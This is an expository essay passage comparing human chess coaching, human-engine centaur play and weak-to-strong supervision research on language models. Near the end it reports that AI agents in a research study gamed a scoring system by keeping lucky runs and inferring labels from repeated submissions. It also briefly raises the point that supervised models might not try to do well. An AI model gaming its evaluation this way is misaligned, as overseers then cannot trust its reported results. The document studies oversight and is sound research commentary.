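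Dvoretsky's collection of positions had gaps even though it was carefully checked. Sadler writes in *In Memoriam Mark Dvoretsky* that, during two weeks of study with Dvoretsky, he found a solution to one position that Dvoretsky said none of his other students had found. Sadler's line gave White a small advantage, but the chess program Komodo later found a much stronger move for White five moves into it.

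### Trainers and seconds of leading players

The most prominent current example is Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan, who won the 2026 Candidates Tournament in April by 1.5 points. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) reports that by 3 December he was leading Gukesh, the world champion, by two wins to none at the halfway point of their title match. Roman Vidonyak, an international master, has coached Sindarov since January 2025, and *Javokhir Sindarov's secret weapon* (Shah, 2026) gives him the largest share of the credit.

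Tata Steel Chess' *Sindarov Javokhir* gives Sindarov's rating as 2726, 22nd in the world, for its tournament at the start of 2026. An international master rated between 2400 and 2500 would expect to score between 13% and 21% against him. (Ratings from different decades are hard to compare. Dvoretsky was 37th in the world with 2540, so his gap to Jussupow may look larger than it was.)

FIDE's *Sindarov storms to Candidates victory* (2026) quotes Sindarov after the event on how Vidonyak works with him. Vidonyak reviews what happened at an event, then "points out what I'm doing wrong in certain positions". This error flagging concerns types of position, so it can help Sindarov in future games. Vidonyak also set goals. *Sindarov, Vaishali Triumph* reports that Vidonyak's plan began with qualifying for the Candidates, winning it and then winning the world title.

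It is hard to tell how much of Sindarov's success is due to Vidonyak. Sindarov was about 19 when they started, an age at which many players are still improving. He says his life changed during the pandemic, when he grew tired of playing the video game Counter-Strike for three or four hours a day and began to work very hard at chess. In *Sindarov On The Candidates*, he names the grandmaster Mukhiddin Madaminov as his coach and also mentions friends and family who supported him.

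Colodro's *2025* (2026) reviews Sindarov's first year with Vidonyak and describes a relatively modest rise in rating, although Sindarov won the World Cup that year. He played few events, which limits how far a rating can move, but excellent results in a few tournaments can also involve a good deal of luck.

Other trainers have been further below the top players in strength. Vladimir Grabinsky, an international master who coaches the Ukrainian youth team, reached his peak rating of 2407 in July 2003. At that rating, his expected score against a grandmaster rated 2500 was 37%, but twelve of his students became grandmasters. Alexander Shakarov was only a national master, and he coached Garry Kasparov, world champion from 1985 to 2000. Kasparov also had other help, including occasional training with Dvoretsky.

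Leading players also employ seconds, assistants who help them prepare for a particular event or opponent. Some seconds are very strong. ChessBase's *The hour of the seconds* (2026) reports that Nodirbek Abdusattorov, one of the world's best players, agreed to help Sindarov with the title match. But Gobet and Campitelli mention that Ruslan Ponomariov recruited Sergey Karjakin to help with a world championship match when Karjakin was 11, more than half a year before he became a grandmaster. Much of a second's work is finding new opening ideas, and a good idea can be useful even if a weaker player found it.

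These cases do not show how often help from a weaker player works, because people rarely write about international masters whose students did not improve.

### Lessons, study and ratings

To look for an effect of coaching, Gobet and Campitelli asked 104 players in Argentina, from weak amateurs to grandmasters, whether they had ever had lessons from a coach.

| Level | Players | Average national rating | Had ever had a coach |
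|---|---|---|---|
| No international rating | 39 | 1780 | 67% |
| International rating but no title | 39 | 2030 | 85% |
| FIDE master (usually above 2300) | 13 | 2165 | 92% |
| International master | 10 | 2300 | 100% |
| Grandmaster | 3 | 2445 | 100% |

Players who had had a coach were rated 168 points higher than players who had not, after adjusting for group practice (hours spent studying or playing with others). A player with that advantage would expect to score 72% against the lower-rated player. In the same calculation, ten times as much group practice was associated with a rating 243 points higher, so the difference for having had a coach was about the same as for five times the group practice.

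The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from 79 to 257 points, partly because only about 20 players had never had a coach. When Gobet and Campitelli also adjusted for solitary study, age, number of chess books and starting age, the estimate fell to 138 points, with a margin of error from 21 to 254.

*The role of deliberate practice in chess expertise* (Charness, Tuffiash and colleagues, 2005) surveyed two larger samples, about 400 tournament players in total. Players with more lessons had higher ratings, but serious solitary study was the strongest predictor of rating in both samples. Grandmasters had spent about 5,000 hours studying alone in their first decade of serious chess, nearly five times as much as intermediate players.

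Burgoyne, Nye and colleagues, including Charness, later reanalysed these data in *The Impact of Domain-Specific Experience on Chess Skill* (2019). They pooled the two samples, leaving 377 players with a known peak rating. They combined private and group lessons into one measure, and study, tournament play and chess books into another. Other things being equal, a player one standard deviation above average in lessons had a peak rating about 51 points higher, compared with about 166 points for study, play and books.

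When Burgoyne and colleagues entered each activity separately, private lessons still predicted a higher peak rating but group lessons did not. Neither kind of lesson predicted peak rating for players aged 44 or older. Older players may remember their early lessons less accurately, so this doesn't necessarily mean the lessons mattered less to them.

Burgoyne and colleagues also tested a prediction of deliberate practice theory. If a teacher makes practice more effective, an hour of study should add more to the rating of a player who has had lessons than to that of a player who has not. They found no sign of this. When they allowed the effect of study to depend on lessons and books, they could explain only 0.2 percentage points more of the variation in ratings. However, their data recorded how long each player had taken lessons, not how good the trainer was, and the researchers suggest that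 world-class coaches might still make study more effective.

### Who gets the best trainers

None of these results can separate the effect of coaching from the tendency of promising players to get coaches, and to get the best ones. Players improve at very different rates. One of Gobet and Campitelli's players reached master level (a rating of 2200) after 3,016 hours of practice, and another after 23,608. A trainer with room for one more student will probably choose the fast learner. In that case, players with trainers would have higher ratings for the same amount of practice even if the lessons were useless. The same doubt applies to Grabinsky's twelve grandmasters, because a national youth coach works with children who have already done well.

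Starting age also complicates the comparison, because players who had been coached tended to have taken up serious chess younger. About one in four of those who began seriously by the age of 12 became an international master or grandmaster, compared with one in 55 of those who began later. Gobet and Campitelli's second estimate adjusts for starting age, but neither study could adjust for talent, or for parents who pay for lessons and also drive their child to tournaments.

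Some errors could instead make coaching look less effective than it is. A trainer may help mainly by persuading a student to study more, and a comparison between players with the same hours of study leaves that benefit out. A player might also hire a trainer because their rating has stopped rising.

The surveys contain no data on the trainers' ratings. Gobet and Campitelli asked players whether they had had a coach and at what ages, but not who the coach was. So even if lessons do cause improvement, these data cannot show whether a trainer rated 200 points below the student is any worse than one rated 200 points above. Testing that would require an experiment that randomly assigned players of similar strength to stronger and weaker trainers.

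A trainer with a low rating can still change how a student divides their time between playing and practicing. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* followed 44,213 players on the website Chess.com, who spent more than 90% of their time there playing games. Activities closer to deliberate practice were associated with 3.61 times as much improvement per hour. The players chose their own activities, so those who did more of this practice may also have been more motivated to improve. But if the practice caused even half of the difference, a trainer could help many amateurs by getting them to replace some of their games with it.

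### What engines changed

Chess engines are programs that analyse a position, recommend moves and estimate which side is winning. ChessBase's *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* notes that engines equalled the best human players decades ago and are now widely considered far stronger. Players can treat an engine's evaluation of a move as ground truth because it is much more reliable than a grandmaster's, though it isn't a mathematical proof.

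Before strong engines, a trainer who thought a grandmaster had made a mistake had to prove it by analysis, which the grandmaster was usually better at. The trainer would miss some errors and sometimes "correct" a good move. Now both can check a disputed move with an engine in minutes. This should raise the recovery rate, because the trainer overlooks fewer errors, and lower the disruption rate, because the trainer can test a correction before suggesting it. An engine can also check the answers to training positions, as Komodo did with Sadler's solution.

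The student can find the mistakes with the same engine the trainer uses, so the trainer can concentrate on why they happened. Suppose an engine marks 30 serious errors in a grandmaster's last 50 games. Learning the better move in each case is of little direct use, because the same positions will rarely occur again. But the trainer might notice that 12 of the errors came from overlooking a quiet defensive move by the opponent, and that the student had spent less than a minute on nine of those 12 moves. The student could then practise on positions where the opponent has such a defence, and make a habit of looking for one before attacking.

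Finding a pattern in a student's errors takes a good understanding of chess, but much less than playing the moves does. The trainer also has to check that the advice worked. If the student made 12 errors of that kind in 50 games and eight in the next 50, the drop could easily be chance, so one good tournament is weak evidence.

The engine has no record of what the student was thinking. A grandmaster may play the same bad move for any of three reasons: they overlooked a defence, saw it but thought it failed, or saw it but were short of time. Each needs different training. The trainer can find out which happened by asking what the student expected the opponent to do. It is probably best to ask before turning on the engine, because a player who has seen the right answer may misremember how close they came to finding it.

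The engine's first choice is not always the best advice. It may lead to a position that is winning only if the player finds ten difficult moves in a row, while a slightly weaker move wins without much risk. Insisting on the engine's move could then make the student's results worse. Choosing between the two moves requires knowing what this student can handle, and a trainer who has watched the student for years may judge that well despite being the weaker player.

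None of the surveys measured whether trainers became more effective once they had engines. Gobet and Campitelli asked whether players played against chess programs, and the answers had a correlation of only 0.11 with rating, compared with 0.35 for having had a coach. But playing against a program is different from using one to analyse mistakes, and today's engines are far stronger than those of 2007.

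Some causes of error have little to do with chess. Sindarov said the last week of the Candidates was the hardest of his life and that he slept very badly in the final days. An engine would show only a tired player's mistakes, while a trainer who had breakfast with Sindarov might have noticed before the game that he was tired.

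## Human players who directed stronger chess engines

In freestyle chess, people tried to improve on the play of chess engines. Anyone could enter a tournament, alone or in a team, and consult any program during the game. A person and an engine playing together became known as a centaur.

*The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes an early match between players using engines. In 1998, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played each other, each with a PC beside him. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with engines they tied 3–3. Kasparov thought the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

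### The amateurs who won in 2005

The website Playchess held a freestyle tournament in 2005. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that about 50 teams played in the qualifier and that grandmasters and prominent computer teams joined at the next stage. Each side had an hour per game, plus 15 seconds per move.

The winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire. Steven Cramton, a school soccer coach, had a US rating of 1685, and Zackary Stephen, a database administrator, was rated 1381. Some of their opponents were rated 1,000 points higher, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Without computers, a player that far behind would expect to score about 0.3% of the possible points. In the final, they won one game and drew three against Vladimir Dobrov, a grandmaster who had the help of engines and a colleague rated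 above 2600.

Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They ran several engines on three ordinary computers. In each position they usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, based on their own experience or on what the engines agreed on. The two men then explored different lines separately, and when one of them found something promising, they compared the engines' evaluations of it. They knew how each engine tended to judge certain types of position. They also watched for the horizon effect, where an engine misjudges a move because the consequences lie just beyond its search depth.

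They did much of the work before the game. Dobrov had found a good answer to their preferred opening in the first game of the final, so in the third they switched to another, which Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. Their sixteenth move came from a correspondence game played months earlier. By then they had two more minutes on their clock than at the start, and Dobrov's slow replies suggested that he was past the moves he had prepared.

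On move 23, nearly all of Cramton and Stephen's engines ranked the same pawn move first. The pair played a queen move instead because they thought it would force Dobrov to misplace his own queen. They won, but that does not prove the queen move was better.

Cramton and Stephen were performers as well as coaches because they made the final choice of every move. But they could not have found most of the moves themselves, and they contributed mainly by deciding what the engines should examine and which engine to trust.

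### Did process matter more than strength?

Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". He found it more remarkable that this combination also beat a strong human with a machine and a worse process. He argued that the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers made up for the grandmasters' better understanding of chess and other teams' faster machines.

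The tournament is only modest evidence for this. A single decisive game settled the final, and grandmasters led the other three semifinalist teams, so being good at chess was little or no handicap. The amateurs' process is also hard to separate from their chess knowledge, since they had studied their openings in depth and chose some candidate moves from experience.

There is some reason to think their success was more than luck. ChessBase later reported that Cramton had qualified for the final of the eighth freestyle event, this time under his own nickname. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) cites a study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch that found no relationship between the same people's results in ordinary and freestyle tournaments. However, weak players probably enter freestyle events only if they are good with computers, while grandmasters may enter on the strength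 of their chess. This difference could hide a real benefit of chess skill.

Kasparov also writes that Hydra, a chess supercomputer playing alone, was no match for a strong human player with a relatively weak laptop. But the laptop ran a different program, so the result does not show how much the person added. A better test would compare the same program with and without human help.

### Teams of two programs

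Shoresh and Loewenstein, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, tested this with a program in place of the person. Centaur players had reported that much of their success came from knowing where they were better than their engine and where it was better. This is surprising because the engines of the time were already stronger than any human. The researchers wanted to know whether someone has to be better at chess than both members of a team to judge which one to trust.

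The team paired two chess programs, Maia and Leela. Maia was trained on human games to play as people do, at a rating of about 1900. Leela learned by playing against itself and has a style that people find alien. Neither program looked ahead. When they chose different moves, a "manager" decided which one to play.

Shoresh and Loewenstein tried three kinds of manager:

- The expert was a strong version of the engine Stockfish, which scored both moves and chose the higher.
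- The trained manager saw only the board, not the two moves. It learned from the results of games which member to trust in which positions, and could not play chess itself.
- The oracle played out both moves to the end of the game against a copy of the actual opponent, then chose the one with the better result.

Each team played 1,000 games against a weak setting of Stockfish. In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong. The table shows the percentage of available points scored.

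| Player or manager | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35.2% |
| Maia alone | 40.0% |
| Expert manager, shallowest search | 47.8% |
| Expert manager, best result | 50.1% |
| Trained manager | 54.4% |
| Oracle | 79.9% |

The trained manager performed about 100 Elo points better than Maia alone. Choosing at random between the two programs scored between their individual results, so the gain came from the manager's choices about when to use each one.

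At its deepest search, the expert would have scored 94.2% against the same opponent if it had chosen its own moves, but as a manager it never got much above 50%. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the expert evaluating each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. It could therefore choose a move that required a precise follow-up neither Maia nor Leela would find. A human trainer who insists on an engine's move that the student cannot handle makes the same mistake.

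The trained manager had learned a little about chess, although nobody had taught it how the pieces move. An analysis of its network showed that it gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to other pieces. There was no sign that it predicted Maia's or Leela's moves. Some knowledge of the task therefore seems useful for deciding whom to trust, but far less than it takes to play well.

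Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia fixed and paired it with three increasingly strong versions of Leela, against stronger opponents. This is closer to a person working with a much better engine. Both managers still improved on Leela alone when the gap in strength between Maia and Leela was smallest, the expert by more, but neither improved on it at the two larger gaps.

The oracle still produced large gains in the most unequal teams, though it used Maia's moves less often. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that the weaker member can still help in a few important positions, which are hard to identify. This may overstate Maia's contribution. Some of the gain came from the oracle's access to the opponent's replies, and a second set of moves would have given it more outcomes to choose from even if Maia had no particular strength in those positions.

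Suppose a weaker player has the better move in only three of 100 disagreements with a stronger one. A manager who recognises all three, but also wrongly overrules the stronger player in a tenth of the other 97, will make about ten bad changes and three good ones. The break-even condition for coaching implies that as the gap between the players grows, the manager has to become much more selective just to avoid doing harm.

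The experiments had no human players, and the managers could only choose between two moves. Cramton and Stephen could have their engines analyze further, which may be more valuable than choosing between two moves.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have far more time to direct engines. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines in most events, and a typical time limit is 50 days for ten moves. Edwards (2023), in *USA’s Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, describes in detail what a person could still add.

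In 2017 Jon Edwards played Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. Edwards had prepared a bishop move that engines rejected because it seemed to lose a knight. He had written a book about sacrificing a bishop near the enemy king, and he saw that such a sacrifice would win four moves later. The engines' evaluation didn't change for days, but when he set up the position after the sacrifice and let them search deeply, they confirmed the win. Lobanov had often played this opening, but his computer had never found the idea.

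This is close to prompting, because the engine could detect the win once Edwards directed it to the right position. It was also safe, because Edwards could check the idea before playing it. A bad suggestion would have wasted computer time without losing him the game.

Ideas like this have become much harder to find, and the results of world championship finals suggest how much. The table combines figures from Nickel (2015), in *Correspondence Chess*, with Edwards's results for the 32nd final and the ICCF's reports on the last two finals.

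| Final | Started | Games finished | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26th | 2010 | 135 | 81.5% |
| 27th | 2011 | 136 | 88.2% |
| 28th | 2013 | 121 | 90.1% |
| 32nd | 2020 | 136 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022 | 136 | 92.6% |
| 34th | 2024 | about 57 | 100% |

Even the recent figures understate the rise in draws. In the 32nd final, which Edwards won on tiebreak with two wins and 14 draws, one player lost 13 games. Among the other 16 players, 116 of 120 games were draws. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) attributes all ten wins in the 33rd final to the sudden death of the former champion A.S. Dronov. Every other game was a draw, and ten people now share the title.

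Tani's next *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026) says that 54% of games in the 34th final had finished by August 2026, "unfortunately all in draws". Some of the remaining games could still end in a win, since a player with an advantage has a reason to keep playing.

High draw rates extend beyond the finals. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) reports that about 95% of games between top-rated ICCF players end in draws, while weaker players draw much less often. Glickman names powerful engines as a primary cause. Elite players' ratings had largely stopped changing, and in 2023 the ICCF adopted a new rating system that Glickman designed to account for this. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that around 98% of games in many tournaments are draws.

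If chess is a draw with good play on both sides, as these results suggest, then even excellent human advice cannot produce a win when both engines make almost no losing mistakes. A draw therefore doesn't show that the human added nothing, because the engine had no room left to improve its score.

ICCF (2025) announced a trial of games that start from unbalanced positions of the kind used in engine championships. One player has to turn an advantage into a win, and the other has to avoid losing. The trial should make differences between human-engine teams easier to see, but measuring the human contribution would also require having engines play the same positions alone.

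### When and why people stopped adding strength

The human contribution seems to have faded gradually, and sooner in fast games than in slow ones. Shoresh and Loewenstein write that centaurs consistently took first place in the eight freestyle tournaments from 2005 to 2008. But ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that a 32-processor machine playing alone came first among 112 entrants in the qualifier for the sixth event. That machine had unusually powerful hardware, so its result does not rule out that a person could have improved its play.

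Draws came to dominate later freestyle events, as they had correspondence chess. In *Draws are getting cheaper, are 15W enough?*, a player who uses the name Ozymandias recalls an event in which the top 20 lost only a couple of games between them and the draw rate was above 99%.

Edwards dates the turning point in correspondence chess to the arrival of engines that evaluate positions with neural networks. He writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that shortly before then, people could still win by out-researching their opponents. The draw rates that Nickel collected were already rising in the early 2010s, so neural networks probably finished a decline in decisive games that had begun with ordinary improvements in software and hardware.

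The people who improved on their engines' play in 2005 were correcting particular weaknesses. Engines calculated tactics extremely well but searched to a limited depth and often misjudged long-term plans. In 1982, Kopec and Bratko had also found that machines were better at tactical problems and people were better at positional ones, especially those involving pawn structure. When Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for a similar pattern in their trained manager's choices, familiar features such as material and pawn structure explained very little, so a person would have no simple rule for when to overrule a modern engine.

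The gap in strength also grew. Kasparov tied matches with two leading programs in 2003, and ChessBase's *Kasparov on machine intelligence* quotes him as rating today's machines at about 3600. If human and computer ratings are comparable, even Javokhir Sindarov would expect to score less than 1% against them. Very strong programs still have blind spots, including peculiar positions that people can reason out, but such positions seldom decide a game.

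The better process also stopped being an advantage once nearly everyone had it. Edwards writes that all the players in his final had powerful computers and almost all knew how to use them well. He denies that anyone could match them by running Stockfish on a laptop. Choosing openings and restarting the search in rejected lines still take a lot of human time, he says, but this work now mostly prevents losses.

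Edwards thinks the main remaining hope of winning is to manoeuvre patiently in positions where the pawns are locked. He tried this in the final against Sergey Osipov, with a four-step plan to force Osipov's pawns onto worse squares. Forcing one pawn forward one square took 37 moves. Edwards believed he could force the next advance too, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50. He tried something else, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

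## Strong models trained on the labels of weaker models

Freestyle and correspondence chess players directed engines without changing them. People can also change a model by training it on examples. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when those examples come from a source that is worse at the task than the model being trained.

The researchers worked at OpenAI and were thinking about future models whose work people cannot reliably judge. If such a model writes a million lines of complicated code, a reviewer may be unable to say whether the code is safe to run. Burns and colleagues had no superhuman model to study, so they put a small language model in the place of the person and a large one in the place of the superhuman system. Their experiment has three steps:

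1. Train the small model on correct answers to a task, then have it label new examples. A label is an answer attached to an example, such as "true" or "false" for a claim, and some of these labels will be wrong.
2. Train the large model, or student, on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model could do.

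They then calculate the performance gap recovered:

(result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model scores 60%, the student trained on its labels scores 75%, and the ceiling is 80%. The student has recovered (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 75%, of the gap. A student that only matched the small model would recover 0%.

### Language tasks, chess puzzles and reward models

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language tasks, turned into yes-or-no questions, and on chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move. The third kind of task was reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, so this task is the closest of the three to real supervision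 of AI.

| Task | Gap recovered | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% with very weak labellers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest labellers, over 40% for some small gaps | Fell |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Stayed low |

Students almost always beat their labellers, but most remained far below the ceiling. In chess, training on the labels of much weaker models made some students worse, and they solved fewer puzzles than the same model did with no puzzle training.

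Large gaps between the small model and its student were the problem in chess, so Burns and colleagues trained a series of increasingly large models. The small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for an even larger one, and so on. This improved the chess results, especially for the largest students. It helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling, where a larger gap had not lowered the share recovered.

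Another change worked much better on the language tasks. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. Burns and colleagues added a second term, called an auxiliary confidence loss, that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when it differs from the label. With the smallest labeller and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made results slightly worse for smaller students, as one would expect, because overruling the labeller helps only if the student is usually right when they disagree.

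### Why a student can outdo its labeller

During its initial training on text, the large model already learned much of what these tasks require. The labels mainly indicate which of its abilities to use, so training on them is a form of elicitation.

Suppose a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets most of them right, but takes sarcastic praise literally. A large model that can already recognise sarcasm and favourable opinions is then trained on these labels. Nearly all of them fit a simple rule, that a review is positive if the reviewer liked the film. To reproduce the mistakes as well, the large model would have to learn a further rule about sarcasm, and brief training may not teach it that.

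Two of Burns and colleagues' findings support this explanation. First, larger students agreed with their labellers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although training rewarded agreement and the larger models had more capacity to learn the mistakes. Second, training on the flawed labels made the correct answers easier to find inside the large model. A simple classifier trained to read those answers from the model's internal values was 72% accurate before the model trained on weak labels and 78% accurate afterwards. A large model fully trained on correct labels was 82% accurate.

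With enough labels and training, however, the student will learn its labeller's mistakes too. A student that copied its labeller perfectly would recover none of the gap. When the gap was large, students' accuracy often rose and then fell before they had seen every training example once. Stopping at the best moment would have increased the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct answers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that the number of weak labels alone can determine whether the student beats its labeller, and that an intermediate number works best.

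The kind of mistake labellers make matters as well as the number. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example with two sets of labellers that have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 6 when the labellers' largest errors follow a pattern it can represent, and 3 when they follow one it cannot represent and therefore cannot copy. The most accurate labeller is therefore not always the best one to learn from, just as the best players of the word game did not give the best advice. The paper's proofs cover a simple class of learners, so they may not describe the training of a large language model exactly.

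### Choosing between answers instead of writing them

A weak model that writes poor answers may still recognise a better one. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) used this ability to repair the training data.

Ye and colleagues began with answers written by a weak model and split them in half. They trained a strong model on each half and had it answer the questions in the other half, so that it could not repeat answers it had memorised. A weak judge then compared each new answer with the old one. They replaced up to 15% of the old answers with new ones the judge preferred, retrained the strong model from scratch and repeated the process.

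Researchers usually use such comparisons to train the strong model directly on the judge's preferences. Ye and colleagues compared their method with a common version of this approach, direct preference optimisation, on school mathematics problems. The weak model had 2 billion parameters and the strong one 7 billion. The table shows the percentage of problems the strong model solved.

| Round | Iterative label refinement | Direct preference optimisation |
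|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.5 | 35.9 |
| 2 | 37.4 | 35.2 |
| 3 | 38.5 | 34.6 |
| 4 | 37.9 | 34.1 |

Ye and colleagues think training a model directly on preferences teaches it to exploit the judge's mistakes. Developers can prevent this by keeping the model close to its starting point, but then the model keeps the errors it learned from the original answers.

The weak judge was necessary. When Ye and colleagues replaced old answers with the strong model's new ones without using the judge, performance fell, even though the strong model was more accurate than its training data. They suggest that training a model repeatedly on its own unchecked output degrades it.

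The researchers also tried the method with people, who had one to two minutes to write each answer and up to a minute to compare two. One person, asked to explain a random forest, described an unmapped woodland. Another person preferred the strong model's answer, which correctly described a machine learning method. Refinement again did better than direct training on preferences. But many of these people could presumably have written good answers with more time, so the result is weaker evidence about supervisors who could never do the task well.

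### Labels from the strong model itself

If the strong model already has the ability, it may not need anyone else's labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had models label their own training examples without outside answers.

The method searches for a set of labels that fit together. It scores a set by how well the model can predict each label from all the others, and subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The search starts with a few random labels, often eight. It then adds or revises labels one at a time, keeping changes that raise the score and occasionally accepting one that lowers it.

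Models trained on these labels did almost as well as models trained on correct ones. They scored 77.0% against 78.1% at judging solutions to mathematics problems, and 90.9% against 92.0% at judging claims about common misconceptions. They scored 68.0% at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, compared with 65.5% for models trained on human labels.

Wen and colleagues also tried a task that people do badly, guessing which of two blog posts was written by a man. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, while the method reached about 80%, the same as training on correct labels. The model did not need human labels, which would have been poor training examples here.

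The method cannot reveal what a particular person wants. Wen and colleagues invented a user who preferred poems that mentioned the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. The model's labels were no better than random guesses. A labeller with no talent for poetry could have shown the model this preference with a few examples.

If a model has a consistent misconception, its labels could fit together, score well and reinforce the mistake. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this limit, in which such methods succeed when what the model has already learned approximates the truth well.

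### Nearly closing the gap

The best results since 2023 come close to the ceiling. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, achieved these by training a small network to predict from the labeller's internal values whether each label was correct, then training the student only on the labels rated most likely to be correct. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly. The first two rows are averages over five multiple-choice tests, and the third is for competition mathematics.

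| Labeller and student | Labeller | Student before training | All weak labels equally likely to be used | Most trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1B and 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |

On multiple-choice questions, about 98% of the labels that the network selected from the small Qwen3 model were correct, so the student learned mostly from right answers to questions the small model could handle. The method still needs correct answers to a similar test to train the network, and it worked less well when the type of task changed.

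The first row also shows a problem with "performance gap recovered" as a measure. Without filtering, the weak labels raised the student's score by 0.9 points, or 12% of the possible 7.4-point improvement. Burns and colleagues' formula gives 83% for the same result, because it starts from the labeller's score of 43.1%. It would have given 81% before the student was trained on the weak labels. The student's own earlier score is the better starting point for judging what a weaker coach contributed.

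In the mathematics test, the labeller's ability hardly mattered. The 8B student reached 26.0% with unfiltered labels from the 1.7B model and 26.8% with labels it had produced itself. Much of the benefit seems to come from practising on the problems rather than from information the student lacked.

The highest figure for the original measure, 97% of the gap recovered, comes from Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues). Nine AI agents spent a total of 800 hours looking for better training methods. The task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, with small Qwen models as labeller and student. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap after spending seven days tuning earlier methods.

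The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this by keeping the luckiest of many training runs, or by changing one answer at a time and using the score to work out the correct label. Some of the 97% may therefore reflect fitting to the test. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, which suggests that the improvement was partly real, but another leading method failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, it gained 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

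### How much this resembles coaching

A labeller gives its own answers to the questions. It does not watch the student, question it or point out its mistakes, so it does little of what the coaches of surgeons and chess players do. Training on its labels is more like learning from a weaker player's games. A grandmaster who had never seen a chess variant could read club players' games, work out what they were trying to achieve and soon play it better than they do. The grandmaster would learn the rules and the aim from those games but would already have most of the skill.

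Iterative label refinement is more like coaching, because the weak judge looks at the strong model's answers. Weak models can also serve as critics, as in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026). *Allspark* (2026) describes recent methods that pass on how training changed a weak model, instead of passing on its answers. This could help a strong model that already gives better answers than the weak one but has not had the same training.

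Coaches assume that the performer is trying to do well, but a model might not be. Even if it is, Burns and colleagues warn that supervising a superhuman model may be harder than supervising the models in their experiments. A superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so it could learn to reproduce human labellers' answers, including their mistakes. The large models in the experiments had no comparable practice at imitating small ones.

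The strong models had probably also been trained on text resembling many of the language tasks, whereas a superhuman model's knowledge may not appear in any human text. To test whether this explained the results, the researchers used AlexNet, an older image-recognition program, to label pictures for models that had been trained on unlabeled images. In a later version of the paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) report that these models recovered about 40% to 60% of the gap.

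## Small models that advise and criticise larger models

A small model can criticise a stronger model by reading its answer and commenting on it, much as Osteen commented on Gawande's operations. It can also advise the stronger model on a particular task, sometimes before the stronger model has tried it. A weak model that only labels training examples does neither. The stronger model still does the work, so a small model might help with a task it cannot do itself.

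If a stronger model does better after receiving a smaller model's comments, the comments may have contained useful information, or the stronger model may just have benefited from a second try. Many experiments introduce the comments and the second try together, which makes the critic's contribution hard to measure.

### Answer, critique and revision

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* tests a procedure in which a larger model answers a question, a smaller model critiques the answer, and the larger model revises its answer using the critique. The smaller model does not have to find the right answer, since it may be enough to point out that the reasoning is incomplete or that the answer ignores one of the question's conditions.

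The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests. GPQA Diamond has difficult multiple-choice science questions. IFEval checks whether a response follows explicit instructions, such as a minimum length. The AIME problems come from a school mathematics competition. B stands for billions of parameters (a model's internal values).

| Test | Larger model | Critic | First answer | After critique and revision |
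|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Phi-4, 14B | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 50.5 | 52.0 |
| IFEval | Phi-4, 14B | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 61.6 | 72.1 |
| AIME, 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3, 8B | Qwen3, 1.7B | 71.7 | 75.0 |

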